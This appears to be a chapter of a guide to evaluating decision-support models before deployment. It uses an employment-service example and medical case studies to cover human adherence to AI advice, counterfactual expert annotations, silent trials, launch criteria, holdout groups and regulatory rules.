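The rate for wrong advice is usually less certain than the rate for right advice. In only 48 of the 736 decisions that Chanda and colleagues collected was the physician initially right and the advice wrong. Physicians switched to the wrong answer in 35% of those 48, with a 95% interval from about 22% to 49%. A developer should run the simulation with both ends of that interval.

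Some studies report a cruder measure, the share of all advice that people followed, which includes advice they would have agreed with anyway. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, switching to a richer interface raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 43.8% to 35.4%. Because 75% of the advice was correct, the share of appropriate responses rose from about 62% to 67%. At the same rates, the richer interface would do worse with a model that was right less than about 47% of the time.

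The physicians also followed CORA's advice more often when they thought its citations supported it. When they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, they adopted 77% of right advice, and when the advice was wrong, they abandoned their own right answer 65% of the time. When they thought no source did, the figures were 34% and 8%. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so this doesn't prove that citations caused the difference, but it is a good reason to test the model with the same explanations that users will see.

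### Do people with a model beat either alone?

Agarwal and colleagues ran one of the most careful tests of this question, using a 2019 algorithm that was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists. Seeing the algorithm's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to those predictions but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Confident predictions that a condition was absent improved their accuracy, while uncertain predictions reduced it. The predictions also improved the accuracy of radiologists who were unsure and reduced the accuracy of those who were confident that the patient was healthy.

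The radiologists seem to have made two mistakes. They gave the algorithm too little weight relative to their own judgment, and they treated its estimate as independent evidence when both were based on the same X-ray. For example, suppose half of patients have a condition, and a shadow on one patient's X-ray leads both the radiologist and the algorithm to estimate a 70% chance that the patient has it. If both estimates rest on the same shadow, the combined estimate should still be 70%. A radiologist who treats them as independent multiplies the odds, 7:3 by 7:3, and gets 49:9, or about 84%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the algorithm alone.

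Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The result depended on who was better to begin with:

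| Better alone | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| Human | +0.46 |
| AI | −0.54 |

In one set of experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' data, people classified photographs of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

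The comparison with the better of advisers alone and the model alone matters to a service that could let the model decide by itself. If the law requires an adviser to decide, the relevant comparison is with advisers alone, and the average result was good by that standard.

Newer studies with skilled participants partly agree. The dermatology results fit the pattern for an AI that is better alone. CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), compared with 82.6% for the physicians who used it. By contrast, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found that teams with AI beat both the humans and the AIs alone. They studied 23 expert trivia players competing in tournaments, on questions written to suit the differing strengths of humans and AIs. Each team gave a first answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. Teams rarely missed a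 correct suggestion (3.9% of opportunities) or accepted a wrong one (1.7%). But when one AI repeated the team's own wrong answer, the team failed to switch to the right one 64.5% of the time.

The teams sometimes reached a right answer that neither they nor the AIs had given at first. Something similar happened in the sepsis experiment, in which 228 American critical care physicians each judged up to six cases. They chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time with a single recommended treatment, although following every recommendation would have led to an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. When the advice was poor, many chose a treatment one step away from it, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and these treatments were optimal far more often than ones further from the advice.

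The improvement over unaided physicians was not quite significant (p = 0.077), so it is only suggestive evidence that poor advice can help. The result does show a limit of the adherence formula, which assumes that people either accept the recommendation or keep their first choice. A simulation with random adoption would have predicted that this model made decisions worse. When a decision has more than two options, developers should record the final choice as well as whether it matched the advice.

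Experiments may also stop too soon for people to learn when to trust a model. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback. Among experiments in which the AI explained its advice, people working with the AI tended to outperform the better of the person or the AI alone when they got feedback (g = 0.30, though the interval included zero), and did worse when they didn't (g = −0.31). No study had randomised the feedback, so other differences may explain the gap.

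Advisers at work wait a year to learn an outcome, if they ever do, so feedback after every file in the employment service's test would teach them something they wouldn't learn on the job. The feedback would be realistic only if the service also planned to train advisers that way.

### Asking experts about decisions not taken

Experts can also help fill in the outcomes missing from a replay. For each past case, the service could ask experienced advisers how likely the person would have been to find work under the other decision. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, call these answers counterfactual annotations and show that the obvious way of using them is wrong.

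Suppose one past case succeeded (1), another failed (0), and the decision made no difference to either. Every policy is then worth 0.5. An expert annotates only the first case, and correctly says that it would also have succeeded under the other decision. If the analyst adds this answer to the data as a third case, the average becomes (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2/3, because the successful case now counts twice. Tang and Wiens instead split each case's weight between the recorded outcome and the annotations, so that each case still counts once.

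If experts annotate every case and the weights are equal, the estimate uses the recorded outcome where the adviser and the model agreed, and the expert's answer where they didn't. In the 1,000-case replay, they agreed on 560 people, of whom 236 found work. If the experts are accurate, they will expect 176 successes among the 320 people whom only the model would send and 48 among the 120 whom only the advisers sent. The total is 460, or 46.0%, the same as the earlier estimate.

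Now suppose that the experts think too highly of the course and give the 320 people a 65% chance of work, not 55%. The estimate rises to 49.2%, and the apparent gain doubles from 3.2 to 6.4 points. Tang and Wiens give a general formula for this error, which in words is:

bias = average over cases of (share of the evidence about the model's choice that comes from annotations × error in the annotations)

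The model recommends the course for 40% of people, and 80% (320 of 400) of the evidence about sending them comes from annotations. The bias is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.2 points. Collecting more annotations from the same experts would not reduce this bias.

The service could estimate the experts' error by having them predict the outcomes of the 80 people who did go, without telling them what happened. If they predict 65% and the true figure is 55%, the service can subtract 10 percentage points from their predictions for the people who didn't go. This works only if the experts are equally optimistic about both groups.

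Tang and Wiens tested their method on simulated sepsis patients, using annotations generated by a computer program. The biased annotations were based on the assumption that later treatment would follow existing practice, not the new policy.

| Data used | Typical error in the estimated policy value |
|---|---|
| Past records only | 0.113 |
| Accurate annotations added as extra cases | 0.128 |
| Accurate annotations, properly weighted | 0.013 |
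| Biased annotations, properly weighted | 0.070 |
| The same, after estimating and subtracting the bias | 0.028 |

Even biased annotations were better than none here, but real clinicians could be biased in ways that are larger and harder to estimate.

Annotations can also correct for confounding if the experts have information that the analyst lacks. In the version of the replay where advisers had sent the keener people, experts who could judge keenness from interview notes would bring the estimate down from 46.0% to the correct 42.8%. But if the advisers who turned people down also write the annotations, they may defend their old decisions.

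### Does behaviour in the test match behaviour at work?

Mistakes on past cases don't harm patients or put participants' jobs at risk, so participants may try less hard or accept advice more casually. Paying for accuracy partly tests whether this matters. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accurate estimates, and it made no significant difference. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an online experiment with 876 people, in which AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 20 percentage points when nothing was at stake and by about 13 when something was. Neither experiment could reproduce the responsibility that a doctor feels for a patient.

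People may also pay more attention than usual because they know researchers are watching. Agarwal and colleagues compared their participants with the radiologists who originally read the same X-rays in hospital, and found no discernible difference in accuracy.

Two studies of breast screening had radiologists reread mammograms they had first read at work, and found differences in opposite directions. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) found that radiologists did better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and differed less from one another there. *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013) found reasonable agreement between the two settings for ten expert readers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their test readings scored 0.69 to 0.73 against their original reports, compared with 0.77 when another group read the same images twice under identical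 conditions. The ten readers tended to detect more cancers in the test than at work, but the difference was not significant.

Missing information may explain part of the disagreement. Soh and colleagues note that readers in earlier studies had extra images or computer assistance at work that they lacked in the laboratory. In their own study, agreement was lowest when they withheld the patient's previous mammograms. In the chest X-ray experiment, clinical history brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. An adviser who reads a file loses more than that, because she can't question the jobseeker and won't hear about an upcoming interview. The service should at least include the notes from the original meeting. Without them, advisers will probably override the model less often than they would at work, and for worse reasons.

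These comparisons measured accuracy, not adherence. The test also differs from real work in a way that directly affects adherence, because the experimenter shows advisers every recommendation. If advisers at work looked at the model's output for only 37% of their jobseekers, as the Swiss caseworkers did in 2005, and those cases were typical, the simulated gain would fall from 1.36 points to 0.50.

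## Running the model silently on live cases

The tests so far use closed cases. The employment service's next step is silent running, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, in which the model scores jobseekers as they register but advisers don't see its recommendations.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the model. The developers fix its version, its settings and the rule that turns a score into a recommendation. If they keep improving it during the run, the results describe a mixture of models. Any correction means starting a new run.
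2. Connect it to live data. The model reads each record from the system it will use after launch, at the moment when it would have to make its recommendation.
3. Hide the output from the advisers, and from managers who might mention it to them.
4. Log every case. The log holds the time, the inputs exactly as the model received them, the recommendation and the adviser's decision. It also holds the cases in which the model produced nothing.
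5. Fix the pass marks before the first case. Otherwise, people who want to launch can look through the results for a number that seems good enough.
6. Follow the outcomes for as long as they take to mature.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation sets its targets with clinical experts before it even builds a model, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*. Its measures include workload, such as the number of alerts per shift. The employment service might choose these pass marks:

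| Measure | Pass mark | When the service knows |
|---|---|---|
| Jobseekers with a recommendation before their first interview | At least 98% | After a week |
| Jobseekers recommended for the course | 35–45% (40% in the replay) | After a month |
| Cases where the model and the adviser disagree | 39–49% (44% in the replay) | After a month |
| AUC of the 12-month forecasts | No more than 0.03 below the replay | A year after the last registration |

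About 830 people register in a month, which is enough to estimate a share of 40% to within about 3 points either way.

Much of the work is engineering. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) describe software they used at three institutions to run models silently on scanned tissue slides. It searches the laboratory's system for new cases on a schedule, submits each slide to the model once, and records what happened. They list possible failures, including eligible cases that the search misses, unavailable slides, jobs that crash, and results that arrive too late to be useful. A replay can't reveal most of these because the analyst starts with a finished file of cases.

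### What live data reveal

Some inputs arrive late. Suppose the model uses past earnings, and for 30% of jobseekers this information reaches the service only after their first interview. The archive contains earnings for everyone, so a replay of past cases won't reproduce the gaps unless someone saved each record as it stood on the day of the interview. In the live system, the model treats missing earnings as zero and recommends the course for 70% of the people affected instead of 40%. Out of 2,500 people in three months, it recommends the course for 1,225 (1,750 × 0.4 + 750 × 0.7) when it should recommend it for 1,000.

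*DEPLOYR* (2023) reports a silent run of 12 models that predicted laboratory results. Their AUCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past records. Possible reasons included changes in the data, and inputs that seemed to be available in the data warehouse but weren't available in the live system. *DEPLOYR* recommends basing the final decision to deploy on results from the silent run.

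The mix of live cases can also differ from the mix in the training data. In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) ran a hidden model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for 296 days. It made 115,905 predictions of the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days, covering 77,973 patients. About 20% of the people in the training data had attempted suicide, but the live data had only about one recorded attempt for every 900 predictions. As the researchers expected, the predictions were miscalibrated. They used outcomes from the first five months to correct the predictions, and the corrected predictions passed a calibration test over the next five months.

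The model's AUC was 0.90 in development, 0.80 across the medical centre and only 0.54 in psychiatric settings. Staff could not see the predictions, so they could not act on them and distort the measured accuracy, as happens after launch. But their ordinary care still affected the outcomes. Walsh and colleagues suggest that psychiatric care may partly explain the poor result in those settings, because it is likely to address suicidal behaviour directly.

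A silent run also measures how often the model and the staff disagree now, which limits how much the model can change. In the replay, for every 1,000 people, the model would have sent 320 whom the advisers didn't. If the advisers have since started sending half of those 320, 160 remain. With 30% adherence and the same average benefit of 10 points, the expected gain falls from 0.96 points to 0.48.

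### A kidney model that stopped working

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model that would have failed badly if their Toronto hospital had launched it straight away. It was for infants with hydronephrosis, a kidney swelling caused by poor drainage. The swelling often goes away without treatment, but some infants have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors monitor infants with the condition using repeated ultrasounds and sometimes painful tests that involve radiation. The model estimated the probability of an obstruction from ultrasound images.

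The researchers started with 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients and tested the model on a random fifth of them. From August to December 2020 they ran it silently on 523 new scans. The clinical team treated patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the predictions. The AUC fell from 0.90 in the first test to 0.50 in the silent run, which is no better than guessing. The model flagged every kidney as obstructed, including 387 that were not obstructed.

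The researchers suspected three changes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42% compared with 36%. The original images were processed JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files, only some of which were processed.

The researchers first gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, which hardly helped. Putting the new images through the same preparation steps as the old ones didn't solve the problem either. They then saved the prepared images as JPEG files and loaded them again.

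| Model | Tested on | AUC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Other kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random fifth of the original scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent run | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added | First silent run | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Images re-saved as JPEG | First silent run | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Re-saved, with age and side | First silent run | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
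| Retrained on both sets, images only | Second silent run | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |
| Retrained on both sets, with age and side | Second silent run | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The file format accounts for nearly all of the collapse. The random test couldn't have revealed this problem because the training and test images came from the same JPEG collection. The 0.85 is probably slightly too high, since the researchers tried several corrections on the same 523 scans until one worked. The second silent run, on 711 new scans, was a fairer test.

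Even the final model would have raised many false alarms. In the second run it flagged about 73 of the 75 obstructed kidneys, but also about 290 of the other 636, so only about one in five flagged kidneys was obstructed. The researchers had set the cut-off to catch 90% of obstructions and it caught 97%, so a stricter cut-off might remove some false alarms. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list choosing cut-offs as one use of silent trials.

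The study counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgment and the family's wishes. The model may therefore be partly predicting what surgeons do, and running it on live cases doesn't solve this problem.

The researchers used the silent period to ask families about the use of AI in their care. Of the 44 who responded, 68% supported it. Some of the others worried that AI would replace their contact with the doctor.

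### Choosing how many cases to flag

A more recent study, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026), used silent running to decide what chest X-ray software should flag. The software looks for 124 findings, and hospitals have to choose which of them should move an X-ray up the queue for a radiologist's report. The software ran silently in seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester on 13,802 X-rays that GPs had requested in June and July 2024.

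Two months is too short to find out which patients had cancer, so the researchers used 1,282 past patients with confirmed lung cancer to measure how many cancers each rule would flag. They used the live X-rays to measure the workload.

| Findings that trigger priority | Past cancers flagged | Live X-rays flagged | Flagged per day, all trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% | 25 |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% | 50 |
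| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% | 87 |

The clinicians chose the 32 findings. The researchers assumed that 1% of the live patients, or 138 people, had a detectable cancer. On that assumption, going from 18 findings to 32 would flag about seven more cancers in two months, with roughly 210 extra priority X-rays for each additional cancer. Going from 32 to 41 would flag about two more, with over 1,100 extra priority X-rays for each.

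The workload figures are counts from live data, so they are fairly reliable. The cancer figures are weaker. The past patients all had X-rays on which the original radiologist reported an abnormality, so the sample leaves out cancers that radiologists missed. The 1% is also a guess based on earlier studies. Bramley and colleagues show that varying it from 0.5% to 2% barely changes the share of cancer-free X-rays that the software correctly leaves alone. But the share of priority X-rays that show cancer rises from about 2% to 9%, which matters to a radiologist deciding whether the flags are worth attention. The research team included staff of the company that makes the software.

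### How other teams run silent trials

Tikhomirov and colleagues' 2026 scoping review of silent trials in medicine identified 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries, according to Campanella and colleagues. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the trials varied widely in their methods and measures. Some concentrated on measures that weren't clinically useful, while others did the bare minimum and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. There are no formal guidelines, although McCradden and colleagues' international group is writing some. Individual protocols exist, such as the one for intensive care that Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022) published. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a model has "passed a silent trial" unless the developers also publish what they measured and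 the pass marks.

Terms for this kind of testing vary, as El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, which summarises a review. For example, *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a "silent deployment" at Singapore General Hospital in which staff did see the output. Five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions about patients awaiting surgery, then put their questions to the chatbot and recorded whether its answers matched what they had decided with the senior physician. This variant can show where staff and the model differ, and staff can explain why. But staff may apply what they learn from the chatbot to their next decisions, so later cases may not show how they would decide without it.

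### What stays unknown

In a fully silent run nobody sees the recommendations, so the service can count 16 a day but can't learn whether advisers would read them or how they would respond. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* (2026) recommends reporting both concordance and override rates from shadow mode. Concordance, the share of cases in which the model and the clinician agree, is easy to measure, but an override rate isn't, because a clinician can't override advice she hasn't seen. Some of the apparent overrides would have been adoptions if she had seen the advice.

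The log from a silent run, like replay data, doesn't contain counterfactual outcomes, so estimating the model's policy value from it requires the same estimators and carries the same risk of bias. The log has better inputs than a replay because it contains exactly what the model received.

Running a model silently doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) reports that Great Ormond Street Hospital in London silently ran a model of children's length of stay for six months, covering 1,052 admissions. Its researchers could check the forecasts month by month because most children soon go home. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (2026) describes a model at an Amsterdam hospital that scores each day's cardiology outpatients for their risk of an unplanned hospital stay or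 death within two years. The hospital will have to wait two years to check a forecast fully. Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the important one, but this introduces the problems of surrogate outcomes.

### When the hidden model flags someone in danger

An employment service can hide a model's recommendations for a few months without much harm, but a hospital that does the same may be keeping staff from seeing a prediction that their patient is about to attempt suicide or develop sepsis.

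One argument for keeping the prediction hidden is that nobody yet knows whether it is any good, the reason Walsh and colleagues gave for not sending alerts. False alarms can do harm, and patients in a silent trial receive the care they would have received anyway. Kwong and colleagues describe the silent trial as a minimal-risk environment in which researchers can discover a model's failures without exposing patients to them.

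The opposing argument is that a good enough prediction creates a duty to act. *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty*, a set of 2018 recommendations on AI and suicide prevention, argues that if AI can make reliable and valid predictions of suicide, the risk may count as foreseeable, which calls for action to keep the patient safe, from a simple safety check to a formal risk assessment. It also warns that policymakers must weigh such action against privacy and confidentiality.

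These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the argument for acting applies only to predictions that have proved reliable, and the hospital uses a silent run to find out whether they are. But the case for keeping predictions secret weakens as evidence accumulates. After five months, Walsh and colleagues had outcomes from thousands of patients and could judge the model much better than on the first day. A hospital could decide in advance what evidence would end the silent period early, as drug trials often do.

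Whether to act on a prediction also depends on what acting would involve. In the group that the Vanderbilt model rated most at risk, there was one attempt for every 271 predictions. That would be poor grounds for detaining anyone, but it might justify a few questions from a nurse, and Walsh and colleagues considered screening at that rate feasible. A hospital could have a clinician outside the treating team review the most extreme flags and step in if the patient's record supports them. The researchers would then need to analyse those patients separately, because the model had affected their care. Leaving all the predictions unread until the run is over avoids the dilemma in practice, but it is still a choice the hospital has made.

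Hospitals also differ on who should approve such a choice. Vanderbilt's ethics board approved the study there and waived patients' consent, because asking everyone across a health system wasn't feasible. The Manchester team treated its run as a service evaluation that needed no formal ethical approval, and the Singapore hospital's research office decided that ethics review was unnecessary. Review seems the better default for a model that predicts emergencies, because the board can decide in advance what happens when the model makes an alarming prediction about a patient.

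## Deciding whether to launch

After silent running, the employment service has four kinds of evidence about the model but no live results. The table compares the four tests with the live randomised study that the service hasn't run.

| | Speed | Cost | Risk to people | Exposure to confounding | Human response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Days or weeks | Low | None | High, unless past decisions were close to random | Not observed |
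| Simulation with human response | A few days more | Low | None | Same as replay | Assumed |
| Tests on past cases | Weeks | Moderate (staff time) | None | Low for adherence, high for the benefit of each decision | Observed, but in a test |
| Silent running | Weeks for faults, over a year for outcomes | Moderate (engineering) | Low, unless the hidden output concerns an emergency | Same as replay | Not observed |
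| Live randomised study | Two years or more for a 12-month outcome | High | Some people may get worse decisions | Low | Observed at work |

Replay, simulation and silent running all rely on advisers' own choices, so the same confounding affects them all, and agreement among them is weak evidence. Tests with advisers add evidence of how people respond, but they usually score decisions with the replay's estimates of benefit.

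When evaluation methods share a weakness, a good result may justify a live test rather than a launch. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, replayed past advertising auctions to choose a rule for the minimum price of a slot. The best rule raised revenue by 47.7% in the replay, by 45.8% on a cautious estimate and by 43.9% on data from a later period. Several simpler evaluation methods would have led to launching the same rule. But none of these methods could show how advertisers would react to higher prices, for example by bidding less or using up their budgets sooner. Shekhar and Howard's procedure has four possible verdicts (launch, test live, hold or redesign), and the weakest unresolved assumption limits which one a developer can choose. Here the verdict was to test live, which doesn't prove that a direct launch would have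 gone badly.

### A launch grid

The employment service is still uncertain about adherence and about what share of the people the model recommends would find work if they all took the course. The replay's estimate of that share is 55%, which is too high if advisers had been picking the people most likely to succeed.

Suppose the true figure is 51%. Then 204 of the 400 people the model recommended in the replay would find work if all of them attended the course. Of the 80 who did attend, 44 found work, so 160 of the other 320, or 50%, would find work if they attended. Without the course, 45% of those 320 found work, so attending would raise their rate by 5 points rather than 10. The gain with full adherence would then fall from 3.2 points to 1.6.

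Suppose also that the model must raise the employment rate by 0.5 points, or 50 jobs a year, to be worth its cost. The cost should include any extra course places as well as the software.

| Success rate if sent | 10% adherence | 30% adherence | 60% adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (no hidden confounding) | 0.32, fails | 0.96, passes | 1.92, passes |
| 51% | 0.16, fails | 0.48, fails | 0.96, passes |

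Three of the six cells pass. The figures assume that advisers adopt recommendations at random, and they all come from one formula:

gain = adherence × 0.4 × (success rate if sent − 47%)

Here 0.4 is the share of jobseekers whom the model recommends, and 47% is the success rate at which the gain disappears.

Adherence is more useful to find out first than the success rate. The launch fails in both rows at 10% adherence and passes in both at 60%, so in either case the service could decide without learning more about confounding. The success rate matters only when adherence is between about 16% and 31%. This ranking depends on which success rates the service thinks possible. If advisers were perceptive enough to bring the success rate down to 47%, the launch would fail at any level of adherence. At 60% adherence, the launch passes as long as the success rate is above about 49%.

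A test with advisers on past cases would give an adherence rate within weeks. If 20 advisers read 25 files each, they would disagree with the model on roughly 220 of the 500. If they adopted the model's recommendation in 40% of those cases, the 95% interval would run from about 34% to 46%, or slightly wider because each adviser's habits affect all her answers. But if advisers at work look at as few recommendations as the Swiss caseworkers did in 2005, 60% adherence in the test would mean about 22% at work, which is in the range where the success rate matters.

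The easiest way to check the success rate is to add the advisers' interview notes to the replay. A lottery for course places would be more reliable, but to distinguish a 51% success rate from 55% with confidence, the service would need to send about 1,200 people on the course, chosen at random from those the model recommends, and then wait a year. That would use more than half of the 2,000 places, so a lottery makes sense only if adherence turns out to be in the middle range.

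The grid also doesn't account for chance. At 30% adherence, a replay of 10,000 cases gives an interval of 0.57 to 1.35 points, which is entirely above the break-even point. A replay of 1,000 cases is too small to rule out a loss.

### Between yes and no

The service can launch the model for only some jobseekers. In an earlier example, the model raised employment by 5 points for warehouse and factory workers but by 1 point for office workers. At 30% adherence these gains become 1.5 and 0.3 points, and only the larger one reaches 0.5 points. Whether to leave out office workers depends on how the service pays for the model. If it pays per jobseeker, it should probably leave them out, but if it pays a fixed fee for the software, a gain of 0.3 points may be worth having.

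A partial launch also suits groups for which the replay has no evidence, such as people over 60 if advisers never sent any of them. However, groups chosen because they did well in the replay may have done so partly by chance (the winner's curse), so the service should confirm the choice on another year's records.

A staged launch starts with a few advisers and expands if nothing goes wrong. For example, ten advisers might use the model for two months, then a quarter of all advisers, then everyone. The service should write its stopping rules before the first stage, because people who have spent a year preparing a launch can usually justify continuing.

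| Measure | When the service knows | Pause the launch if |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | After a month | It is below 16%, where the model can't pay for itself |
| People who leave the course in their first month | After two months | The share is 5 points above the usual rate |
| In work after 12 months | After more than a year | The rate is significantly lower than without the tool |

The employment rule will come too late to use in the early stages. If each stage lasts two months, everyone will have the tool before the service knows anyone's 12-month outcome. The service can slow the rollout or accept that in the early stages it will detect only problems that show up quickly.

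Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the service compares employment rates five times as results arrive and pauses if any difference is significant at the 5% level. If the model has no effect, there is about a 14% chance that at least one check will be significant. Using a level of about 1.6% at each check brings the overall chance back to 5%.

### Leaving a random group without the tool

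The service could also launch the model for most people and randomly choose some to go without it. A larger group without the model would allow a more precise estimate of its effect, but fewer people would get its help now. The table assumes a true gain of 0.96 points and uses the same 5% significance level and 80% power as the earlier calculation of trial size.

| Share without the tool | Jobs lost each year | Smallest gain detectable from one year's intake | Smallest gain detectable from three years' intake |
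|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 4.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 25% | 24 | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 50% | 48 | 2.8 points | 1.6 points |

Holding back a quarter of the intake loses half as many jobs as holding back half, and can detect gains almost as small. Neither design could reliably detect a gain of 0.96 points in three years. With 60% adherence, the gain would be 1.92 points, which we could detect by holding back a quarter of three years' intake. If adherence is lower, the held-back group is still useful for ruling out a large benefit or a large harm.

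The service has to plan this comparison group before launch. Once everyone has the tool, the only people without it are those whose advisers refuse to use it, and they aren't a fair comparison. Taking the tool away from a random group later wouldn't measure the same effect, because advisers who have used it for a year may have changed how they choose. It would also miss the first year's intake, who may be the people the service most wants to learn about.

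The software has to hide recommendations for the chosen group but still record them, as the researchers did for the comparison group in the 2005 Swiss trial. Staff and any ethics board also have to agree to the arrangement. The service then gets outcomes that the model hasn't influenced, which it can use to retrain the model without the feedback problem in Boeken and colleagues' simulation.

Wisconsin's dropout warnings had no random comparison group, so researchers who evaluated them years later had to rely mainly on the few pupils near a cut-off.

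### Does a launch need a trial first?

One view is that offline gains should never justify a launch without a trial. The best argument for this view is that offline estimates have been badly wrong in ways nobody could detect from the records. In the Swiss refugee trial, for example, the gain in third-year employment was less than half what the replay had projected.

Joshi and colleagues describe a model that may do worse in use than it does on past records. It looks for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap and common test. The records show who has the disease only for patients who also had an echocardiogram, which is 20 times more expensive. Doctors had a reason to order that second test, so the disease is probably more common among those patients. If a hospital used the model on everyone with an ECG, a larger share of its warnings would probably be false alarms.

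Joshi and colleagues accept that randomisation is sometimes impossible, and recommend careful analysis of ordinary records in those cases.

The opposing view is that waiting also harms people. If the model would bring 96 extra jobs a year, waiting two years for a trial would mean 192 fewer jobs, and the people who miss out don't appear in any incident report. If the Swiss refugee trial's estimate is right, about 50 more adults in its comparison half would have had a job in the 36th month under the algorithm's placements.

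Trials are also hard to repeat. A service that retrains its model every year would replace it eight times during the trial needed at 30% adherence. Joshi and colleagues favour trials but acknowledge that they are expensive, and that even designs which adapt as results arrive may not keep up with improvements in AI. They suggest that developers may need new methods, such as safe micro-randomisation. Micro-randomisation generally means randomising many small decisions, for example whether to show each recommendation.

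The benefits lost by waiting are a strong argument against a trial that delays the launch for everyone, but a weaker one against a launch that leaves a random group without the model. In the employment example, leaving out a group of 25% means 24 fewer jobs a year, compared with 96 fewer if everyone waits. If the service can train only a few offices at a time, choosing their order by lottery adds no delay. The random group can also stay in place while the model changes. Comparing outcomes with that group then measures the effect of using whichever version is current, although it can't show whether the latest update made things worse.

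Some experimenters try to reduce further the number of participants who get the worse option by assigning more of them to the one that seems to be working. In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) studied when this is worth doing. In one simulation, a treatment raised the success rate from 10% to 80% in one group, made no difference in a second and cut it from 80% to 10% in a third. Adaptive methods that took account of a person's group did clearly better than fixed rules there, but there was little to gain when the treatment helped everyone equally. The simulator used the same success rates that had generated the past data, so they describe it as a best case. They also treat offline estimates as a way to pick promising candidates, not a guarantee of how those candidates will rank in live use. An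 adaptive experiment would be of limited use to the employment service, because a year of jobseekers would have passed through before any 12-month outcomes were available to guide assignment.

The need for a trial before launch depends mainly on what happens if the model is wrong. A poor recommendation about a training course wastes a few weeks or months of someone's time, and the employment service can withdraw the tool. Withholding radiotherapy because of a poor recommendation can't be undone, so the cancer centre should run a trial before the model changes anyone's treatment. For the employment service, a launch with a random group seems reasonable if adherence in the test is well above 31%, even after allowing for recommendations that advisers won't open.

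### What regulators require

In the United States, the rules for hospitals' tools depend on whether the software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes decision-support software from that category if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its current interpretation of them in January, in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One criterion, listed in the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices, so the kidney and chest X-ray models described earlier would not qualify for the exclusion. Another, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let professionals review the basis of its recommendations themselves rather than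 rely primarily on them.

Software that meets all four criteria doesn't have to follow the FDA's device rules before or after launch, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The review criterion is about what the software is for, not measured behaviour, and doctors who can check the reasons may still accept bad advice. On 7 January 2026, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

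The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* includes the example of a tool that a regional employment agency uses to match people to apprenticeships. The employment service's model would probably be high-risk too. The Commission's *Essential Services* also lists tools that prioritise applications for unemployment support.

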